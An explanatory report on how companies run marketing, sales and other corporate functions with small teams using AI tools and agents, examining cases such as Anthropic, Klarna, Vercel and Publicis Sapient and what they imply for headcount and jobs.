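# Small AI-equipped teams in marketing and other corporate functions, and their effect on headcount and jobs

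## What it means to run a corporate function with a few people and AI

A corporate function is a department that does one kind of work for the whole company, such as marketing, human resources or finance. Statisticians count functions much as they count industries. The UN Statistical Commission's *Statistical Manual on the Classification of Business Functions* (2022) provides an international scheme for sorting them. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026).

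A company that wanted more marketing used to hire more marketers or pay an agency. Some companies now run all or a large part of a function with one or a few people, while AI tools do much of the production work. These companies may employ fewer people or give the same people other work, and either way the remaining jobs change. Marketing supplies most of the examples because companies adopted AI there first. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from Census data, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, that among American firms that use AI in any function, 52% use it in sales and marketing, more than in any other function.

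### The tasks inside a marketing department

A job consists of tasks, such as writing the headline of an ad. AI takes over some of these tasks, but seldom all of them at once.

When a company launches a new product, someone plans the campaign, deciding which customers to reach, with what message and on what budget. A copywriter writes the ads and emails, and a designer makes the images. A media buyer pays for space on search engines and social networks. Once the ads are running, an analyst reports how many people clicked and how many bought. Throughout, somebody has to coordinate the work by writing briefs, holding meetings and chasing files. A brand manager or a lawyer has to approve everything before it goes out.

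Some of these tasks produce a thing and others settle a question. The table sorts them, and adds how many companies use AI for each, from The CMO Survey (2026), which Duke University runs and for which 308 US marketing leaders answered questions in January. (CMO stands for chief marketing officer.)

| Task | Produces or decides | Companies using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the campaign and its budget | Decides | Not on the survey's list |
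| Choosing which customers to target | Decides | 45.2% |
| Writing copy, making images | Produces | 73.9% (content creation) |
| Buying ads | Both: a person sets the budget, software places many of the bids | 32.4% |
| Reporting results | Produces | 46.3% |
| Coordinating people and files | Neither: it moves work along | 48.9% (nearest category: process automation) |
| Approving the result | Decides | Not on the survey's list |

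These companies use AI most for producing work. In the autumn of 2023, AI use stood at 49.2% for content creation and 24.8% for reporting, and both have since risen by more than 20 points. But nearly half of the companies also already use AI in deciding whom to target.

Coordination can take up a great deal of a department's time, but it is easy to overlook because it produces nothing a customer sees. The Darden School of Business' *Redesigning Work in the Age of AI* reports that one type of campaign at Publicis Sapient, a technology consultancy, needed 50 touchpoints or approvals before a redesign and nine afterward. Teresa Barreira, the company's marketing chief, told Birchall (2026), in *AI can do in minutes what marketing teams spent weeks on*, that many marketing departments spend their time on coordination and that AI has exposed this.

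### From a chatbot to an agent

A chatbot helps with one task at a time. A marketer asks for ten headlines, reads them, picks two and pastes them into the software that runs the ads. The writing goes faster, but the marketer still starts every step and carries the result to the next one.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent told to keep the cost of each new customer below a set figure might read yesterday's results from the advertising platform, pick out the weak ads, write replacements, load them and send a person the list to approve. Daftari (2026), in *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing*, distinguishes such agents, which plan and execute tasks with limited human intervention, from tools that assist with writing or research.

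Reorganizing work around AI affects headcount very differently from adding AI tools to existing jobs, as Publicis Sapient discovered by accident. Its managers first told the marketing staff to use AI tools in their jobs and report back after six months. Results hardly improved because the team had not changed how it worked. The Darden School of Business quotes one manager's comparison with a farmer "plugging electricity into their horse". The staff then mapped every task they did (about 2,000, by Birchall's count) and sorted them into those AI could do alone, those where it could help a person and those best left to people. They built AI assistants for the suitable tasks. The company then linked the assistants into a sequence that could run a campaign from start to finish, with people stepping in at fixed checkpoints.

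Publicis Sapient (2026) reports that a campaign launch now takes three to five days, down from 20, and 14 hours of human labour, down from an estimated 100. The number of manual tasks fell from 80 to 40. If these figures describe the same campaign, the average time per manual task fell from 75 minutes to 21. The company sells the platform that links the assistants, and the hours are its own estimates.

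Managers often convert savings like these into full-time equivalents. A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time employee does, and the unit can count work done by people or by AI. At 40 hours a week, the 86 hours saved on a campaign equal a little over two weeks of one person's work, so a department that launches 24 such campaigns a year saves about one full-time equivalent. Birchall reports that one marketing team saves 5,000 hours a month, which is nearly 30 full-time equivalents by the same arithmetic.

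This does not mean that 30 people have left or could leave. Freed time (the working hours a task no longer takes once AI does part or all of it) is usually spread across several people, with a few hours in the copywriter's week and a few in the analyst's, and somebody has to decide how to use it.

### How automation reaches the payroll

A saving of this kind can show up in a company's accounts in six main ways, with very different consequences for the people involved.

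- Layoffs: the company dismisses people whose tasks AI now does.
- Attrition: people resign or retire, the company does not replace them, and the workforce shrinks without a dismissal.
- Avoided hiring: a growing company never creates posts that it would otherwise have created. Nobody loses a job and headcount (the number of people a firm employs) never falls, which makes this route very hard to see from outside.
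- Lower spending on agencies and contractors: the company brings work in-house or drops it, and the loss lands on some other firm's payroll.
- Redeployment: the company moves employees whose work it has automated to other work in the same firm.
- No change in staff, with more output: the same people make more ads, more reports and more versions of each.

Up to the end of 2025, the last two routes were more common in marketing than cuts. In the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart's survey for *The AI Reckoning* (2025), 17% of marketing leaders said they had reduced headcount because of AI in the previous 12 months, while 69% had kept headcount the same and shifted skills towards AI. Among those at companies with more than $20 billion in revenue, 32% had made cuts, compared with 13% at companies below $5 billion. More of the leaders surveyed, 36%, expected cuts within one to two years. One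 respondent doubted that AI would bring lasting savings, and expected employers to demand more from the same number of staff once AI had raised what each person could do.

The evidence on agencies is mixed. Spencer Stuart's respondents were pulling work back from creative and production agencies, and Chief Marketer, a trade publication, reported a 2025 Gartner finding that 39% of marketing chiefs planned to reduce labour costs and cut agency allocations. Yet the companies in The CMO Survey still give 33.6% of their digital marketing to outside firms, and they expect that share to rise to 34.3% over the next two years. Companies seem to be planning more cuts to agency work than they have made so far.

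Avoided hiring is even harder to identify. Marketing departments in the Duke survey grew by 2.5% over the past year, after 5.4% the year before, and those at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue shrank by 2.7%. These figures are consistent with avoided hiring and attrition, but also with a weak economy. Respondents were more pessimistic about the economy than at any time since the pandemic, with tariffs pushing up prices and holding down investment.

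Spending on staff can also change without a matching change in headcount. Labour accounted for 24.5% of marketing budgets in 2026, up from 21.9% in 2025, according to a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) of 401 marketing leaders, most of them at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Budgets barely changed relative to revenue, so spending on marketing staff rose from roughly 1.7% of company revenue to 1.9%. This could mean more people, or the same number at higher pay. Either way, the wage bill did not promptly fall when AI tools arrived.

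A function can shrink while the firm's headcount does not. Suppose a company of 500 has 20 people in marketing. Three resign and are not replaced, two move to sales, and in the same year the company hires six engineers. Marketing has lost a quarter of its staff, but the company now employs 503 people. Accurate headlines about the department and the company would leave readers with opposite impressions.

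In Census data analyzed by Bonney and colleagues, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. But across firms, using AI within business functions was associated with falling employment, while individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not, once the analysis accounted for function-level use. This doesn't show that AI caused the decline, since firms already cutting costs may also be the ones that automate. It does suggest that redesigning a function matters more for jobs than giving workers chatbots.

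### How common AI is in marketing departments

Most American businesses still do not use AI in any function. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% used it, and 52% of those used it in sales and marketing, or about one business in eleven overall. Bonney and colleagues drew on answers from about 117,000 businesses, though only about one in ten of those asked replied. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of businesses using AI had passed 21%, according to TechInformed.

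Surveys by consultancies give far higher numbers. Daftari cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one function. Much of the gap is probably due to who answers. The Census sample includes employers of every size, and its figure for very large firms in information, finance and professional services is 50% to 60%.

AI is now ordinary in the marketing departments of larger companies. According to Gartner, marketing leaders put 15.3% of their budgets into it in 2026, although only 30% thought their departments were ready to use it at scale. Respondents to the Duke survey estimated that they use AI in 24.2% of their marketing activity, up from 13.1% in 2024.

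How deep the use goes is another matter. For Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Abraham, Wiener and colleagues (2026), in *Moving the Agentic Marketing Transformation from Illusion to Reality*, surveyed 300 marketing chiefs around the world and published the results in June. Asked about their function as a whole, 96% reported a significant AI transformation from end to end. The consultants then sorted the same people by what they had actually deployed:

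- 42% used generative AI only to assist people with single tasks, in a handful of workflows.
- 26% had gone beyond pilots in one or two areas, most often content or the buying of ads.
- 32% had agents working within individual workflows, from strategy to the running of campaigns. Within this group were the roughly 8% of all marketing chiefs who had begun to connect several agents and let them run certain campaigns autonomously.

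BCG sells advice on this kind of change, based its article partly on its own client work, and labels the 42% "at-risk". A consultancy benefits from a survey that shows a group of leaders and a larger group in need of help, so the labels deserve less trust than the counts. Other evidence supports the broad picture, however. In Spencer Stuart's survey six months earlier, no marketing chief claimed to have fully transformed the function. Large marketing departments commonly use AI to help with tasks, but they still rarely use it to run a whole sequence of them.

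Executives expect this to change quickly. *Marketing leaders must redefine roles as AI reshapes expectations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 91% of 282 senior executives surveyed by Gartner in September and October 2026 expected AI to perform at least a quarter of the marketing chief's responsibilities within two years. Forecasts like this have a mixed record. In 2023, American businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. TechInformed reports that their predictions had become close to right by late 2025.

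### Three positions

Many of the marketing chiefs whom Abraham and colleagues surveyed expect a smaller core team. The AI company Anthropic, with its growth-marketing team of one, and the payments firm Klarna serve as examples for the view that a function can shrink to a few people. Kimberly Whitler, the marketing professor at Darden who studied Publicis Sapient, thinks that early job cuts may prove short-sighted and that companies gain more by putting freed time into growth. The software company Vercel is the usual example of a firm that moved staff to new work. Sceptics answer that company cases, meaning accounts of one firm's experience, prove little either way because they lack a comparison group and the firm or its supplier usually publishes them. Oguz Acar, a marketing professor at King's College London, supports the sceptics by telling Daftari that little is known about whether giving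 AI more autonomy creates more commercial value.

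## The case for running a function with a few people

People who think a few people can run a whole function argue that a department spends some of its time producing work and some passing it between colleagues. A copywriter briefs a designer and waits, the designer sends back a draft and waits, and then the media buyer asks both of them for a version in a different size. AI now does much of the production, and one person who writes the brief, makes the ad and reads the results has no colleague to brief or wait for.

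The argument depends on both faster production and fewer handovers, as an invented example shows. Five marketers each work 40 hours a week, 200 hours in total. They spend 100 hours on production, 60 on handovers and 40 on decisions. AI then makes production eight times as fast, cutting it to 12.5 hours. The department still has 112.5 hours of work, enough for nearly three people, and more than half of it is handovers. If one person could take on everything, the handovers would disappear and 52.5 hours would remain, which is more than a 40-hour week for one marketer but less than full-time work for two.

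The example leaves out the time people spend checking, correcting and rerunning what AI produces. If this used up a quarter of the hours saved on production, the total would rise to about 74 hours and the function would need nearly two people. The exact number of people depends on the assumptions, but departments that spend more of their week on handovers gain more by giving the work to fewer people.

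The number of possible handovers also grows faster than the team. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may have to keep each other informed: one pair in a team of two, ten in a team of five, and 45 in a team of ten. The computer scientist Fred Brooks used this point in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. By the same reasoning, a smaller team needs less coordination. The formula gives an upper limit, because not every pair in a marketing department needs to talk.

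A company may gain more from a small team's speed than from the wages it saves. Labour accounts for about a quarter of the average marketing budget in Gartner's 2026 survey, so a department that halved its staff at unchanged pay would save roughly 12% of its budget. A marketer who can replace a failed ad the same day will run many more tests in a year than a team that needs a week to agree on a new version.

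### Fewer handovers in practice

Most of the evidence on handovers comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools and so has an interest in the result. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of interviews with its own staff, reports that product designers needed only two 30-minute calls, instead of a week of back-and-forth, to remove every mention of "research preview" from the company's software. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software on instruction, found every instance, and the designers agreed the changes with the legal team during the work. The legal team still took part, so AI shortened this handover without removing it.

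For most of his career, Austin Lau, a growth marketer at Anthropic, had to ask an engineer to install a tracking pixel (a hidden image that records visits to a web page) and file a ticket if he wanted a custom tool. He had never written a line of code. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that he now builds such tools himself with Claude Code.

AI can also hand over information between colleagues. In *How an Anthropic field marketer uses Claude Code*, Ward (2026) describes turning one weekly sales report into a separate Monday briefing for every account executive he supports. Marketers and salespeople often fail to pass on such information, and one person can now do it for a whole sales team. But this slightly weakens the case for tiny teams, because if AI makes handovers easier, a department of five also benefits and has less reason to shrink to one person.

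Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, told Rachitsky (2026) in *Anthropic’s $1B to $19B growth run* that production had sped up but the handovers between people remained. A typical product team there has five engineers, one designer and one product manager, who decides what to build and gets other departments to agree to it. Avasare estimates that Claude Code lets the engineers do two to three times as much, but the designer and the product manager have gained less from AI and cannot keep up. After one difficult meeting, his head of design joked that even human-level AI would not get six people in a room to agree.

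At Anthropic, an engineer now also does the product manager's job on any project that needs two weeks of engineering time or less, including the talks with the security and legal teams. The company keeps the roles separate on larger projects and is hiring more product managers. Coordination became the bottleneck once production took little effort, as the argument predicts, but merging jobs solved the problem only for small projects.

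### Anthropic's growth marketing team of one

Growth marketing means winning customers through channels whose results a company can measure. At Anthropic it covered paid search, ads on social networks, app stores, email and search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher in search results). Lau alone was responsible for all of this, as what Anthropic calls in its staff interviews a "non-technical team of one".

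He built the system piece by piece, and the two accounts that Anthropic has published fit together roughly as follows.

1. Lau exports a file from Google's advertising platform that lists hundreds of existing ads and how each has performed.
2. Claude Code reads the file and flags the weak ads.
3. Two separate agents write replacements. One writes headlines of up to 30 characters and the other writes descriptions of up to 90, which are Google's limits. Lau split the work because a narrow agent produces better copy and he can find its mistakes more easily.
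4. For image ads, a plug-in that Lau built for the design program Figma drops the new text into a template and makes up to 100 variants, at half a second per batch.
5. A link to the data in Meta's advertising platform lets him ask about spending and results in Claude's desktop app, without opening the platform itself.
6. A log keeps the idea behind each test and its result, and the system reads the log before it writes the next batch.
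7. The finished copy goes into a new file, which gets a manual review before anyone uploads it.

The process is less automatic than the list makes it look. Each of Google's search ads needs 15 headlines, and the copy needs refreshing every few weeks. When Lau starts a new set, Claude Code asks for campaign data, existing copy and keywords, then checks its drafts against written guides to Anthropic's tone, product facts and good practice for this type of ad. He treats the result as a first draft and goes back and forth with Claude over whether each headline has the right tone and stands out from competitors' ads. He still makes the decisions and does much of the editing.

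Lau and the product marketing and copywriting teams supplied the sample copy that Claude works from. One person could run growth marketing partly because colleagues on other teams had already worked out how Anthropic should sound.

Anthropic reports that writing a round of ad copy now takes 15 minutes, down from two hours, and that the team makes ten times as many ads. In the January account, the time per ad fell from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, but later on the same page the saving of nearly 30 minutes is for a whole batch of images. Lau spent 45 minutes to an hour building the plug-in, so by either estimate it saved that much time within about three uses. These figures are the company's own estimates for single steps. Anthropic doesn't report how much time Lau saves over a full working week, or whether making ten times as many ads brought in more customers.

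### How long the team had one member

Lau has confirmed the story. ebizfacts' *The 1-Person Marketing Team of a $380 Billion Company* (2026) quotes him: "i was a one person team for nearly 10 months." He adds that he was the only growth marketer when Anthropic's staff interviews appeared. ebizfacts publishes business ideas and is hardly a neutral outlet, but it quotes Lau directly.

Passionfroot's *Anthropic’s Austin Lau on Building your Growth Engine* introduces Lau as Anthropic's first growth hire, so nobody lost a job to his agents. New functions often begin with one person, and the AI tools may have let Anthropic avoid hiring a second, or perhaps only delay it. Lau was also already at the company when Claude Code came out, so he may have worked alone without it for part of the ten months.

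He was never Anthropic's only marketer. Alongside growth marketing, the company had teams for influencer, customer, digital, product and partner marketing, which reported their own savings. The influencer team saves more than 100 hours a month by having Claude write scripts, which is a little over half of one full-time employee's hours. Customer marketers draft a case study in 30 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

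When Rachitsky asked about the popular story that one marketer drives all of Anthropic's growth, Avasare said the wider growth team had about 40 engineers, designers, product managers and data specialists, who work more on the product than on advertising. He also credited most of the company's growth to its researchers. Annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $19 billion in 14 months. A product in that much demand takes less persuasion to sell, and a one-person marketing team might have struggled at a company with an ordinary product.

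Even after these deductions, the example offers some support for small teams. One person who could not program ran five channels for most of a year at one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, and he built tools that would previously have required engineers. A company of that size and budget could easily have hired more marketers sooner. Growth Talent, a recruitment site, says he did the work of a five-person team but gives no source for the number.

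Anthropic did not keep the function at one person. AirOps' *Inside the Lab*, notes on a talk by Lau, mentions a new SEO hire and explains that Anthropic still looks first for specialists who know their craft and asks about AI second. The new hire's first job was to audit the website and fix its technical faults, using Claude for tasks where the specialist was slow or inexpert. An experienced generalist with AI can evidently keep SEO going, but Anthropic still wanted someone who knew it in depth.

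In the same talk, Lau touched on a weakness of very small teams. He wished he had started earlier on turning expert knowledge into written instructions that Claude and colleagues can reuse, instead of relying on people learning by watching each other. When one person understands all the work, no handovers are needed until that person falls ill, resigns or gets a colleague, at which point everything they never wrote down has to be handed over at once.

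Small teams do have an advantage with tools. Lau's rule is to build a tool when the need is unusual and few people will use it, and to buy one when many people will depend on it and somebody has to maintain it. A plug-in for one user can be crude, but the same plug-in for 50 marketers would need testing, documentation and support, which would use up much of the saving.

### From making ads to choosing what to test

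In the invented department at the start of this section, AI did only production. The case for a few people gets stronger if AI can also take over some decisions. Anthropic's growth team has been testing this. Avasare described a system, then a couple of months old, that runs small experiments on the company's own product. It looks for an opportunity, builds the change, checks its quality and analyzes the results. A person still approves each change, mainly to protect the brand.

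In April 2026 the system handled changes to wording and minor changes to layout. Avasare said its success rate was similar to that of a junior product manager two or three years into the job, and below that of a senior one. The team could not make it work at all with the models available before Claude Opus 4.5, so it had reached junior level within months. Avasare expects the system to need much less human review over time, but thinks people will be needed for much longer to get departments to agree on large projects.

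If he is right, AI will first take over the small decisions that fill much of a growth marketer's week. A one-person function would then be easier to run, but it would also offer less of the routine work that junior marketers learn from.

### Klarna's marketing savings

Anthropic is an example of a company where a function stayed small. Klarna, a Swedish firm known for letting shoppers pay later, is the usual example of an established company that shrank.

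In May 2024 Klarna said it had spent 11% less on sales and marketing in the first quarter, and credited AI with 37% of the saving. By that account, AI cut the sales and marketing budget by about 4%. Klarna also said it was running more campaigns, and that producing a new image now took one week instead of six.

Klarna estimated that AI saved it about $10 million a year. About $6 million came from producing images more cheaply with generators such as Midjourney. The other $4 million came from a 25% cut in spending on outside agencies, including those that had done its translation and production work. Almost all of this money used to go to photographers, image libraries and agencies, so any jobs lost as a result were at those suppliers, and Klarna's own headcount could have stayed the same.

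Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, wrote on social media at the time that the in-house marketing team was half the size it had been a year earlier and was producing more. His claim supports the case for small teams much more strongly than the $10 million figure does, because it concerns Klarna's own staff in a single function. But the smaller team alone doesn't show how much of the work AI took over and how much the company stopped doing.

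### A hiring freeze and higher pay

Klarna stopped hiring for most jobs in late 2023, and as people left, AI took over their work. By November 2025, its headcount had fallen from about 5,500 to about 2,900 in three years, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. Pay for the remaining employees rose by 60%.

Attrition alone can halve a company's workforce in three years if about 21% of its people leave each year and none are replaced. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in December 2024 that employees at technology companies typically stay for about five years, so around 20% leave annually. At that rate, a full hiring freeze would cut the workforce by about half over the same period.

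Unlike layoffs, attrition doesn't let a company choose which jobs to cut, so the vacancies may not be where AI is most useful. If three of four media buyers resign and no copywriters leave, the company has to teach copywriters to buy ads or cut back on ad buying. A hiring freeze therefore works best in a company that can move people between jobs easily, or whose AI tools can cover many jobs.

Without higher pay, employees would have little reason to help automate their own or their colleagues' work. Siemiatkowski promised that some of the money saved on payroll would go into the salaries of those who remained. The saving is therefore smaller than the drop in headcount suggests. Halving the staff while average pay rose 60% cut the wage bill by about 20%. Average pay also rises when lower-paid employees leave, so the typical Klarna employee probably did not get a 60% raise.

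Klarna's business grew throughout. Entrepreneur reported that it had 114 million customers in the third quarter of 2025, up from 87 million a year earlier. In its release for that quarter, Klarna reported that revenue per employee had tripled since 2022 while adjusted operating expenses had risen by only 2%. If headcount halved, that alone would have doubled revenue per employee, and the rest of the increase came from higher revenue. The nearly flat expenses mean that Klarna put what it saved on wages into running a bigger company.

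This is good evidence that a firm can grow for several years while its workforce shrinks by half, but weaker evidence that AI made this possible. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in the spring of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and a company that has hired too many people can lose many of them without AI.

Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to employ fewer than 2,000 people by 2030, down from 2,900. That means shrinking by 7% or 8% a year, far more slowly than Klarna did between 2022 and 2025. Klarna could get there through normal attrition alone, even if it replaced more than half of the people who leave.

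### Klarna's partial return to human customer service

Klarna has found a limit to how far AI can replace people in customer service. In early 2024 it introduced an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, to work from home on flexible terms, so that customers could always speak to a human if they wanted to.

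Klarna kept the automation and restored some of the staff it had expected to do without. Newspapers reported this as a retreat from AI, but the assistant's share of the work kept growing. According to CXM (2025), a customer-service publication, Klarna said on that November's earnings call that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million.

Klarna buys much of its customer service from outside contractors, so most of those 853 full-time equivalents were never on its payroll. This saving, like the $10 million in marketing, comes mainly from paying suppliers less. It has little to do with the drop from 5,500 employees to 2,900, although articles often present the two as if one explained the other.

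The failure in this episode matters to the case for small teams. A customer with a disputed payment needs someone who can judge an unusual case, and the average cost of a conversation does not show whether the customer reached such a person. The problem is milder in marketing, where a company can count cheap ads immediately but may not see damage to its brand for years.

### Klarna's costs in 2026

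In the third quarter of 2026, the latest reported, Klarna's revenue reached $1.01 billion and its loss was smaller than a year earlier, but profit fell short of expectations and the outlook disappointed investors, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

The second-quarter results are more useful here because they split costs by function. The table uses figures from Klarna (2026), in millions of dollars.

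| | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 93 | 128 | +38% |
| Customer service and operations | 51 | 58 | +14% |
| Technology and product development | 120 | 130 | +8% |
| General and administrative | 65 | 91 | +40% |
| Revenue | about 820 | 1,042 | +27% |

Klarna's customer service costs grew about half as fast as its revenue, which is consistent with AI taking on most of the extra work. Its sales and marketing costs grew faster than revenue, but they could have risen without Klarna rehiring marketers, because those costs include advertising and promotion as well as salaries, and a small team can run a large budget. The release gives no headcount, but Klarna told investors that it would spend on marketing in the third quarter ahead of several launches.

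The table shows that the AI savings Klarna announced in 2024 were small compared with a later increase in its spending. AI was saving the marketing department about $2.5 million a quarter, while two years later the company's quarterly spending on sales and marketing rose by $35 million in a single year.

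## The case for moving staff to new work

Klarna let its workforce shrink as AI took over more of the work. Other companies have kept the people whose tasks AI took over and given them other work. Supporters argue that most firms have useful work they never had the staff for, and that employees who already know the customers can start on it sooner than new recruits. They add that a firm usually wants more of anything that becomes cheaper to make, so automation need not reduce the total amount of work.

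Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, had a backlog of this kind in its own sales department. It used to follow up only one in four sales leads (people or companies that have shown interest in buying) because it had too few people to call the rest. One July it gave the job to an AI agent, which by the start of October had gone back to 68,000 leads and sent 156,000 emails. These brought 2,400 replies, 800 meetings and dozens of sales.

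Only about one lead in 85 resulted in a meeting, which may be why nobody had done the work before. In another count, Salesforce says the agent worked on 43,000 leads and produced $1.7 million of new pipeline (deals that may or may not close), or about $40 per lead. A person paid to call these leads might not have earned back their salary. Work that is worth giving to a cheap agent may not justify hiring a person, so a long list of undone work doesn't guarantee jobs for people whose tasks AI has taken over. They need work that is valuable enough to cover their salaries and that AI can't yet do well.

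### How Vercel automated its sales enquiries

Vercel, which sells tools for building and running websites, found such work in outbound sales, where staff approach companies that have not been in touch. Ten of its sales development representatives used to do inbound work instead. They answered people who had filled in the contact form on Vercel's website and worked out which were serious enough to pass on to an account executive, a more expensive colleague who closes deals.

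Jeanne DeWitt Grosser, Vercel's chief operating officer, described what happened next in the Lenny's Podcast episode *What world-class GTM looks like in 2026* (2025). GTM stands for go-to-market, the work of selling and marketing a product. SaaStr, which publishes advice and runs events for software companies, later gave a fuller account. The description below combines the two.

1. An engineer spent days beside the best representative and noted every browser tab she opened to look into an enquiry. She checked LinkedIn, the enquirer's website, the software that the site ran on, and Vercel's own sales records and Slack messages.
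2. The engineer wrote down each check and turned it into a step in an automated workflow. The workflow had to run properly before any AI went into it.
3. An AI agent took over the two decisions the representatives used to make: whether an enquirer was likely to qualify, and what to write back. It also did the research and drafted the reply.
4. The agent ran on live enquiries for six weeks. The best representative reviewed every output and fed back corrections until she had no more to suggest.
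5. Nine of the ten representatives moved to outbound sales. The tenth stayed to check the agent's drafts, edit or reject them, and send them.

Documenting the representatives' work at Vercel was harder than programming an agent to do it. An engineer built the first prototype in a weekend, but nobody had recorded much of what the representatives knew. According to Ultrathink, a newsletter from an AI services firm, the criteria they used had almost nothing to do with the official ones. The newsletter recommends testing such an agent on 90 days of past enquiries until it matches the known outcomes at least 95% of the time. It also gives larger numbers for Vercel, reporting that two of 20 representatives stayed in the role and the other 18 moved to different work.

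The agent was only as good as the representative it copied, who had two years of experience. Grosser, who has 20 years of experience in sales, read some of its replies and realised she would not have sent them. This supports the claim that companies need their experienced staff, because someone who knows the customers has to build the agent and notice when its answers are poor. A company that dismisses these people as soon as the first version works will struggle to improve it.

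### What Vercel gained

The two accounts of Vercel's costs differ somewhat, perhaps because several months passed between them.

| | Lenny's Podcast, November 2025 | SaaStr, about spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People handling inbound enquiries | 10 before, 1 after | 10 before, about 1.25 after |
| Engineer's time to build the agent | 25% to 30% of one engineer for six weeks | 20% of one engineer at the start |
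| Engineer's time to maintain it | Not given | 20% of one engineer |
| Running cost per year | About $1,000 | About $5,000 |
| Quality | Same share of enquiries became sales opportunities | Equal to a human's |

Even at the higher estimate, building the agent took about nine working days of one engineer's time. The conversion rate (the share of enquiries that become sales opportunities) stayed flat, but Vercel needed fewer contacts with each enquirer. Grosser attributed this to faster replies, since the agent works at night and enquiries no longer wait in a queue.

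Grosser said the ten representatives cost well over $1 million a year in salaries. At $100,000 each, the equivalent of one and a quarter representatives costs $125,000. A fifth of an engineer's time, at an assumed salary of $200,000, adds $40,000, and running the agent adds $5,000. Handling enquiries therefore now costs about $170,000 a year, roughly a sixth of the earlier cost. SaaStr reports a 32-fold return, but that figure counts the salaries as savings even though Vercel still pays the representatives.

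Vercel's wage bill therefore didn't fall. The company gained nearly nine full-time equivalents of outbound selling for the price of a small software project. Whether that was a good deal depends on how much the nine people sold, and Grosser gave no figure. Vercel went on to automate 30 other workflows in sales development and raised its representatives' quotas by 30% that quarter, but their actual sales may have differed from the quotas.

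The effect on total employment depends on what Vercel would have done otherwise. If it was going to hire nine outbound representatives anyway, moving its own staff meant that nine outsiders missed out on jobs, and headcount ended up the same as if it had dismissed the inbound team and hired new people. The move would still have been much better for the nine employees, and cheaper for Vercel than paying severance and training new hires. If Vercel expanded outbound sales only because these employees were available, the move saved nine jobs.

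Vercel has used similar agents in marketing and customer support. Tom Occhino, its chief product officer, said at a SaaStr event that about 96% of the company's marketing content now starts as an agent's draft, which a person edits. Another agent handles 93% of customer enquiries without human help. Occhino finds the other 7% useful, because a question the agent can't answer usually points to a gap in the product or a mistake in the agent's setup. Support staff who used to fix the same problem repeatedly can now work on its cause.

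### Publicis Sapient's new job descriptions

Publicis Sapient kept its marketers in marketing but changed their jobs. Its marketing chief, Teresa Barreira, wanted to grow faster than the market without spending more. After a first experiment with AI tools brought little improvement, her team built a system to run whole campaigns automatically. That system also failed because it lacked context and could not tell good work from bad.

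The company then sorted its marketing tasks in 15 workshops, but published counts of the tasks vary. Publicis Sapient's *Our Marketing Transformation Is Now a Business School Case Study* (2026) gives more than 700, of which AI could lead more than 500. Another Publicis Sapient case page gives more than 1,200 and describes over half as candidates for automation or assistance, while Birchall gives 2,000. The team may have kept adding tasks or split them more finely. Estimates of the share AI could take on also vary, and Pastore's *How Publicis Sapient transformed its marketing organization* puts it at 80% of marketing activities. Pastore adds that the company eliminated no roles.

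Marketers, not engineers, built more than 100 AI assistants for these tasks. Publicis Sapient found that an assistant could quickly get about 80% of the way to being good enough, but only someone who knew the work could improve it from there. Unlike most engineers, a content strategist can recognise a strong campaign brief. Keeping people on also gave them a reason to cooperate, which Klarna tried to provide with higher pay.

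The company tracked the time saved and decided how to reinvest it. According to the Darden School of Business, marketers rewrote their own job descriptions and set out how they planned to use the time. Campaign managers became "journey orchestrators", who coordinate campaigns across channels. Public relations staff moved from pitching stories to making them, and the social media team moved from publishing content to creating it.

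By its own figures, Publicis Sapient now runs three to four times as many campaigns at once, tests 20 times as many versions of its ads, and gets 20% more qualified sales opportunities. The figures don't show how much of this is due to the new jobs and how much to everything else that changed over three years, including the quality of the AI models.

A campaign now takes about a seventh of the labour it used to, but the department's overall capacity rose by only 40%. Launching campaigns is just part of what marketers do, and some of the saved time probably went into building and checking the AI assistants. Anyone who planned staffing from the campaign figure alone would greatly overestimate how many people the department could spare.

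Birchall reports 5,000 hours a month for one marketing team, a figure that appears in neither of Publicis Sapient's own accounts. If the hours belong to the company's marketing department and correspond to the 40% gain in capacity, the department works about 12,500 hours a month, equal to about 72 full-time employees. That is a believable size for a large consultancy's marketing department, so both figures could be right.

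### Retraining at IKEA and new hiring at IBM

Vercel and Publicis Sapient moved fairly small groups of people, while the furniture retailer IKEA retrained thousands. Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Billie had handled 47% of customers' queries to the call centres over two years, and that Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021.

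The new work brings in money. Ingka's remote design service, which works by phone and video, sold €1.3 billion of products and services in the financial year ending August 2022. This was 3.3% of Ingka's revenue, and the company aimed for 10% by 2028. Sales came to about €150,000 for each trained worker, though many customers would have bought their furniture from IKEA anyway. The number trained may also overstate how many people changed jobs, since a call-centre worker could complete the training and still spend most of the day on ordinary calls.

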